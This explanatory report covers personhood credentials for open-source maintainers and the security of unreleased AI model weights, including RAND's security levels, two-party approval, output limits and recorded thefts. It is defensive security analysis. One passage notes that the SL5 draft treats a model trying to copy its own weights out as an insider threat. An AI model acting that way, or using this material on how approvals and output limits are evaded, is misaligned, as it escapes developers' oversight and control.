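Idena, a cryptocurrency network, tested personhood checks with real money. It held short sessions in which everyone solved picture puzzles at the same time, so that one person could not easily solve them for two accounts. Each person who passed got one account, one vote and a share of the rewards.

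*Compressed to 0* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) follows the network from its launch in August 2019 to a crisis in May 2022. The puzzles did verify humans, but many soon stopped controlling their accounts. "Puppeteers" paid people to pass the sessions and hand over their secret keys, then voted and collected the rewards in their place. Rewards of $2 to $14 every few weeks were enough to make this worthwhile.

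By May 2022, 23 entities, fewer than 0.6% of those on the network, controlled at least about 40% of the accounts and the distribution of about 48% of the rewards. The largest three had about 19% of the accounts. Sybil resistance as Choudhuri and colleagues define it would not have helped, because each of these entities had as many credentials as accounts, and the credentials came from different real people.

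The same thing happens in hiring. In November 2025, three American men pleaded guilty to letting overseas IT workers use their identities in a North Korean scheme. Two of them also took employers' drug tests for the workers. One man earned at least $51,000, and the others earned less than $5,000 each. An attacker as patient as Jia Tan could easily afford to pay that much.

Relationship credentials should be harder to rent than Idena's accounts. A puzzle session tests whether a person is present for a few minutes, whereas a colleague who has worked with someone for two years may notice when another person takes over the account. This protection disappears if people sign credentials for anyone they meet at a conference. It also fails when a puppeteer has done all the work from the start and hires someone only to attend the meeting.

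### World ID

World, a project co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, uses iris scans to establish that each user is a unique person. A device called the Orb photographs a person's irises and converts the images into a numerical code. If the code doesn't match that of anyone already registered, the system issues a World ID. The holder can later use zero-knowledge proofs to show websites that she is a unique person without giving her name.

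Searching for duplicate enrollments requires a far lower error rate than unlocking a phone. With ten million people enrolled, a system with a false match rate of one in a billion would still wrongly reject about 1% of newcomers as duplicates.

Several countries have acted against the project.

| Place and date | Action |
|---|---|
| Spain, March 2024 | The data protection agency ordered a temporary stop to collection, after complaints that included the scanning of minors |
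| Hong Kong, May 2024 | The privacy commissioner ordered the project to stop scanning faces and irises and called the collection excessive |
| Bavaria, December 2024 | The regulator ordered a deletion procedure that complies with European law; World appealed |
| Brazil, January 2025 | The data protection authority banned payment for scans |
| Kenya, May 2025 | The High Court ordered the deletion of biometric data that the project had collected unlawfully |

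World says the Orb deletes its photographs by default. Since 2024 the project has also split each iris code into pieces held by different organisations, which is safer than a single database because a thief who breaks into one organisation learns nothing useful. But the right to deletion conflicts with the purpose of the system. To stop a user from enrolling again and receiving a second identity, World has to keep enough data to recognise her, so it cannot erase every trace of her iris code.

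Payment causes the same trouble as on Idena. World gave many of its users cryptocurrency for enrolling, and by 2023 traders in China were selling accounts that people in poorer countries had verified. LF Decentralized Trust, which promotes a rival approach, calls any global system that needs a biometric database "an invitation to privacy disaster". An iris scan also seems out of proportion for a software project. Maintainers need to know whether they can rely on a few dozen colleagues, which they can't learn from a worldwide iris register.

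### Contributing under a pseudonym

Some developers have good reasons to hide their names. They may live under a government that punishes work on encryption, have a stalker, or want people to judge their code without knowing their sex or nationality. A rule that required legal names would drive some of them away and do little to stop an attacker with a stolen passport.

Until 2023, contributors to the Linux kernel had to use their real names when they certified that they had the right to submit a change. They now need only "a known identity", but they still cannot contribute anonymously. Asahi Lina, who appears in public only as an animated character, has had code accepted under that name. A developer with a long record under one pseudonym has a reputation to lose, much as a named developer does.

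The objection to pseudonymous developers is that nobody can sue them or warn their next employers. Jia Tan, for example, vanished. Supporters of the new credentials reply that a developer can prove her reputation without revealing her name. She might show that five maintainers vouch for her, that she has belonged to a project for three years and that she is a unique person. If the project bans her, she can't return under another pseudonym, because her personhood credential allows her only one account there.

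Unlinkability limits the value of such a ban. If a developer's accounts at different projects look unrelated, a second project can't tell that the first has banned her. Projects could agree to share one pseudonym for each person, so that a ban from one would apply at all of them, but then anyone could follow her from project to project. Sharing seems justified for people who can publish releases of widely used software, but it would be excessive for someone who corrects the documentation.

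An attacker could also exploit portable reputations. Jia Tan earned his good record through two years of useful work. Under the proposed system, he could have earned honest relationship credentials from Collin and others, then used them to gain trust at projects that had never dealt with him. A project should therefore treat another project's credential as a reason to look at a developer's work, not as a reason to let them publish.

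### When a real and unique person means harm

A developer may be who she claims to be and still attack the project. In January 2022, Marak Squires deliberately broke colors and faker, two npm packages he had written, after complaining that large companies used his work without paying. Programs that relied on colors, which had more than 20 million downloads a week, began printing endless lines of nonsense. Squires was a known person with a long record and the right to publish. Other developers may sabotage a project under threat, for money, or because they change their minds about it years after joining.

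The kernel's developers discussed this limit when they built their web of trust. When Adrian wanted his kernel.org account back, Kletnieks (2011), in *kernel.org status*, agreed with another developer that a signature from Torvalds would prove Adrian's identity but would not entitle him to an account. Kletnieks gave the example of a valid driving licence in the name of Jeffrey Dahmer, the serial killer.

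Gore, Affinidi's chief executive, says using the new credentials "just raises the cost" of an attack. That is plausible for a criminal who needs many accounts, since he would have to find a real person for each. It matters less to a state that needs only one trusted maintainer and can assign an officer to the job for three years.

Some defences work the same way whoever the developer is. A project can build its releases automatically from the public source and require a second maintainer to approve them. In xz, this would have forced Jia Tan to put the missing instruction in the public source, where others could read it. But approval would have fallen to Collin, the only other maintainer, who had taken on Jia Tan because he could not keep up with the work alone.

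## Protecting unreleased weights inside AI companies

An AI company with an unreleased model has to limit access to its weights to a small group of employees and the programs they run. The company knows these employees and can revoke their access the same day. But its attackers include foreign intelligence services and its own staff, who would seldom use the access request form for a gated model.

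*Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the research organisation RAND (2024), cites estimates that training cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who copies the weights avoids that cost and can run the model without the developer's monitoring. RAND put the cost of running such a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). The report lists 38 ways to steal weights, including bribery, extortion and getting an accomplice hired.

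### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed about 30 experts from AI companies, government and the security industry, and defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) based on which attackers each could probably stop. Each level includes the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main access measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access by job role, a second login factor, a log of who opened the weights |
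| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Hardware security keys, weights kept only on servers, a record of every sensitive action |
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders | Short access lists, permissions that expire, two approvers for sensitive code, software that lets staff use weights without copying them |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state groups | Physical limits on outgoing data, encrypted processing, a waiting period for code changes |
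| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Complete network isolation, supervision of everyone who enters |

RAND's security levels reflect what experts expect to work, and nobody has measured whether those protections do work. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought SL3 would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies.

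Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, have since drafted requirements for SL5, the highest level. They belong to a task force that wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, over 50 people from AI companies, government, data centres and chip suppliers are taking part. The draft acknowledges contributions from security chiefs at Anthropic and OpenAI, but this doesn't mean either company has adopted it. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who led RAND's study, calls for a national effort to reach the same goal.

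The draft places one closed network inside another. Staff and AI agents run their experiments on the outer network, which has no internet connection. The inner network consists of weight enclaves, each in a single building, which contain the weights and the few programs that need them. Nobody may write code interactively in an enclave, and every program must pass tests and carry a signature before it runs there.

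### Short lists and expiring access

For SL3, RAND suggests letting at most 100 people run their own code on the weights through a system that restricts its output, at most 50 work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and at most 20 make copies.

Suppose each person on a list independently has a 1% chance of being compromised, whether by a bribe, a threat or an infected laptop. For a list of n people,

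P(at least one) = 1 − 0.99ⁿ

P(at least two) = 1 − 0.99ⁿ − n × 0.01 × 0.99ⁿ⁻¹.

| People on the list | At least one compromised | At least two compromised |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 26% |
| 50 | 39% | 8.9% |
| 20 | 18% | 1.7% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.4% |

If each person with access to the weights has an independent 1% chance of being compromised, cutting the access list from 100 people to 10 makes it about seven times less likely that at least one of them is compromised, and about 60 times less likely that at least two are. The 1% is illustrative, and real risks are not independent. For example, if everyone uses the same type of laptop, one flaw in it can compromise the whole list.

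Some of RAND's experts insisted that a company must cut the list of people who can read its model weights to the low tens, while others considered this unnecessary or unworkable. Software that lets researchers work without reading the weights can narrow the disagreement. For example, a researcher can fine-tune a model by sending it inputs and corrections through a restricted program, so she doesn't need to be on the list.

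Hardware keys protect the logins of people who still have access to the weights. At Security Level 2 (SL2), RAND recommends asking for the key again at every sensitive action, or whenever about a minute has passed since the last check. An intruder who takes over an open session will therefore soon need the owner to touch the key.

Permissions should also expire. If 100 people each need access to the weights for one week in ten, only about ten have it at any moment, so a laptop stolen from one of the 100 probably won't give the thief access. Expiry does less against an insider, who can wait for legitimate access or invent a reason to request it, so someone has to check the reason for each request.

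### Two-party approval

Two-party approval requires a second person's consent before anyone can complete a sensitive action, such as copying the weights. Thiergart and colleagues want one of the two people to be a custodian, an employee from the most thoroughly vetted group.

A company can enforce the rule with software that waits for a second approval, or by splitting the key that decrypts the weights. In the simplest scheme, the company generates a random string A as long as the key K and calculates

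B = K ⊕ A,

where ⊕ gives 1 wherever two bits differ and 0 wherever they match. One person holds A and the other holds B. Either string alone reveals nothing about the key, but together they restore it, because A ⊕ B = K. An administrator might switch off an approval program, whereas a missing half of a key is simply missing. For changes to security-related code, RAND considers it critical that nobody can bypass the second approval, for example through a feature that forces a change through or by opening the files directly.

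The requester should not choose the approver. Suppose two of the 100 people who can approve requests are working together. If one of them can choose who approves his request, he picks the other, and the approval requirement gives no protection. If the system picks at random from the remaining 99, he has about a 1% chance of getting his accomplice. Otherwise, an honest colleague sees the request and may report it.

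The system also has to stop him from cancelling a request whenever it goes to an honest colleague and then trying again. If he could make 50 attempts, his chance of getting the accomplice at least once would rise to about 40%.

Choosing approvers at random doesn't help if the approver can't understand the request or approves everything out of habit. It also fails against an outsider who has taken over many employees' computers and can approve his own request. At SL4, RAND therefore recommends waiting at least 24 hours before any change to the code that handles the weights, so that an attacker can't propose and approve one overnight.

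### Limits on outgoing data

Large models are slow to steal through a narrow connection. If S is the size of the weights, f the share that a thief needs and r the most data that can leave per hour, the theft takes

t = f × S / r.

RAND gives the example of a server that releases at most 400 kilobytes an hour. At that rate, a one-terabyte model would take about 285 years to copy. A thief may not need all of it, because a model often works well with its weights stored less precisely, and part of a model may be useful on its own. RAND advises assuming that the useful part is at most a tenth of the model. Copying a tenth would still take more than 28 years.

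The total allowance across all accounts matters more than each person's share. RAND also suggests giving up to 50 approved accounts one gigabyte a month each. One dishonest researcher would need over eight years to remove a tenth of a one-terabyte model, but an intruder who controlled all 50 accounts would need two months. Together the allowances come to 600 gigabytes a year, or 60% of the model, while RAND's suggested ceiling for the total is 1%. A company that adopted the 1% ceiling would have to cut the allowances sharply.

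At SL4, the limit covers every connection and is built into the hardware, for example by using cables with limited capacity. RAND suggests a yearly total of about 5% of the weights' size. For a one-terabyte model, that averages roughly 1.6 kilobytes a second, enough text for perhaps ten people chatting with the model at once. A company could serve more customers by running more copies, each with its own limit, but a popular chatbot would need a great many. RAND's experts argued heatedly over whether such limits are practical.

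Thiergart and colleagues mostly avoid this problem because their main concern is a company that uses its best model internally to automate AI research. Such a company can keep the model's intermediate reasoning inside the enclave and release only the result. They also count a model that tries to copy itself out as an insider threat. Their draft contains no measures specifically for this threat, but a hardware limit applies to anything that tries to send data.

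The same limit makes it hard to train one model across several sites, since the sites must exchange large amounts of data. The draft would require companies to carry any data over the limit between enclaves on encrypted disks. According to the draft, this may rule out such training altogether.

### Isolated rooms and encrypted processing

For researchers who need complete freedom, RAND offers the option of a network with no outside connection, in a room where nobody may bring in or take out electronic storage, since a limit on network traffic doesn't stop someone from walking out with a disk.

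Thiergart and colleagues base their rooms on the US government's rules for handling secret intelligence. The rooms normally have no windows. People enter through two interlocking doors with sensors that detect anyone following close behind, and at least two authorised people must be present. Wireless devices are forbidden. The computers that process the weights stand in shielded racks, because a nearby spy may be able to interpret the radio signals that electronic equipment gives off. The racks must weaken these signals by 100 decibels, which reduces their power by a factor of ten billion.

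Someone who administers the servers could still read the weights from a machine's memory while the model runs. Ordinary encryption protects files on a disk, but a processor has to decrypt them before it can calculate anything. Confidential computing moves that step into a protected part of the chip:

1. The chip hashes the software it has loaded and signs the result with a key that the manufacturer built in.
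2. The system that holds the weights checks the signature and confirms that the company has approved this software.
3. It sends the weights in a form that only this chip can decrypt.
4. The chip decrypts them internally, runs the model and releases only the answer.

An administrator who controls the rest of the server sees only encrypted weights. This protection works only if the approved software has no way to output the weights.

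In 2024, RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was an important next step, though not yet ready for everyday use. Gaps remained in 2026. Thiergart and colleagues report that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips rely on a protected area in a separate processor, and that vendors don't claim their commercial products resist physical attacks. An attacker might also extract data by combining several individually harmless operations. Chip designers need years to add such protections, so AI companies have to ask for them long before they buy the chips.

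### What the companies say they do

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the security measures the company introduced as a precaution with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic says it uses more than 100 controls, including two-party approval for access to weights and a list of programs allowed to run on employees' machines. It also limits outgoing data but calls these limits preliminary. At the time, it could block unusual traffic that it detected, and it expected to lower the limits enough to make undetected theft very difficult.

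Anthropic aimed these measures mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers and said that its defences against more capable insiders needed improvement. Its safety policy at the time did not require this level of security to stop employees who had, or could request, access to the systems that process weights, although these employees pose the greatest risk to a company.

The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI kept some of its technology on computers without a network connection, blocked unapproved internet connections, and used fingerprint scans to control entry to certain rooms. Google DeepMind's 2025 paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* recommends strict control of identities and access, hardened systems and encrypted processing. The paper sets out what a developer should do, so it is weak evidence of what Google already does.

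Outsiders can't tell from any of this how well the controls work. Anthropic wrote the most detailed account itself, and the newspaper relied on people close to OpenAI. A test by an independent team would be much better evidence. For SL3, RAND recommends giving a skilled outside team the system's design, its code and an employee's login, then letting the team try to reach the weights. No leading AI company appears to have published the full results of such a test.

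### Known thefts

| Company | What someone took | Were weights taken? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, early 2023 | Details of its technology from an internal discussion forum | None reported |
| Google, 2022–2023 | Confidential files about AI chips and data centres | None reported |
| Mistral, January 2024 | A compressed copy of a model, which a customer's employee posted online | Yes |
| Anthropic, disclosed February 2026 | Large numbers of Claude's answers, collected through fraudulent accounts | No |
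| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Internal datasets and service credentials | None reported |

RAND counts Meta's LLaMA, and arguably the Mistral model, as cases in which one of the most capable models of its time was permanently leaked. Both developers had already given the files to people outside the company, so tighter control of employees would not have prevented either leak.

Anthropic said that rival developers had used Claude's answers to train their own models, a technique called distillation. The rivals did this without the weights, so controls on employees' access would not have stopped them. Limits on each customer's use can slow distillation but cannot prevent it entirely, because paying customers still have to receive answers.

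In January 2026, a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. According to prosecutors, he copied confidential text into a notes program on his work laptop, converted it to PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account. While he was in China, a colleague scanned his badge at a Google office to make it look as if he were at work. A fingerprint reader at the door would have exposed this. A few thousand pages of text would have been too small to trigger a data transfer limit based on the size of a model.

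In the OpenAI and Google cases, the thieves took know-how, which is harder to protect than weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that this knowledge is spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads, and that some of it can leak in a short conversation. It lists 44 ways to steal it. A company that protects only its weights may still lose the methods that would let a well-funded rival train a similar model.

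There appears to be no public case of a state stealing unreleased weights from a leading AI company. A commentary in War on the Rocks argues that Chinese intelligence services are very likely targeting American AI companies, which is plausible but doesn't show that they have succeeded. The lack of known cases is not very reassuring, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the major state attacks they knew of had never become public.

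### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide adequate cybersecurity for the models and the buildings and machines that hold them. The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how a developer can comply. Signing it is voluntary, and Meta declined. Developers who sign must state which attackers their security is meant to stop, and these must include outsiders without state backing and insiders. The code also calls for encryption, restricted access, staff screening, outside security reviews and a register of where unreleased weights are stored. It sensibly exempts models less capable than one whose weights are already public, since a thief would gain little from them.

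California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfers by insiders and outsiders. Developers must follow their framework and can face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. But the law doesn't prescribe specific controls, so a developer can comply by following a weak framework.

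California also requires developers to report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. Unauthorised access to weights or theft of them counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. A foreign intelligence service could therefore steal a company's best model without the company having to report it under this provision. This is a serious gap, since the authorities would want to know about the theft before anyone was hurt.

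New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The final version largely follows California's approach, requiring developers to publish a framework, but gives them 72 hours to report an incident.

### What the controls cost

Much of this security slows researchers down. RAND notes that popular tools for debugging models and studying how they work require full access to the weights, which its SL3 measures would forbid outside an isolated network. Under the SL5 draft, researchers' code must pass testing and be signed before they can run a new experiment inside an enclave. This delay could also slow safety research, because people who study a model's internal calculations need the weights more than most of their colleagues do.

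Employees give up privacy too. The SL5 draft proposes a long questionnaire modelled on the one for US security clearances, regular rescreening, and closer monitoring of people with more access. People at the middle level would have to report foreign contacts, and those above them would have to report their travel plans. An engineer with family in China would have much more to report than one whose relatives all live in the US, and managers could easily start to treat the reports themselves as grounds for suspicion. Even with these measures, Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting is good enough, because companies can't use the sources available to a government.

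Fingerprint readers mean that an employer holds more biometric data, with the errors and legal duties described earlier. A company should therefore use them only at the few rooms where someone could access the weights.

The strictest measures make sense only for the few people who can copy weights or change the code that protects them. For a company's other researchers, restricted programs and hardware keys remove much of the risk at far lower cost. As with gated downloads, expensive controls are easier to justify when no public model has the same dangerous capabilities.

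At SL4, RAND recommends treating details of the security system as sensitive and using some monitoring that most employees don't know about. This secrecy hinders attackers, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to check a company's claims, and employees who know they are being watched may hesitate to report a danger to a regulator or a journalist. A company can keep its defences secret and still publish who tested them, what kind of attacker the testers imitated and whether they reached the weights. It can also give employees a way to contact regulators that its security team doesn't monitor.
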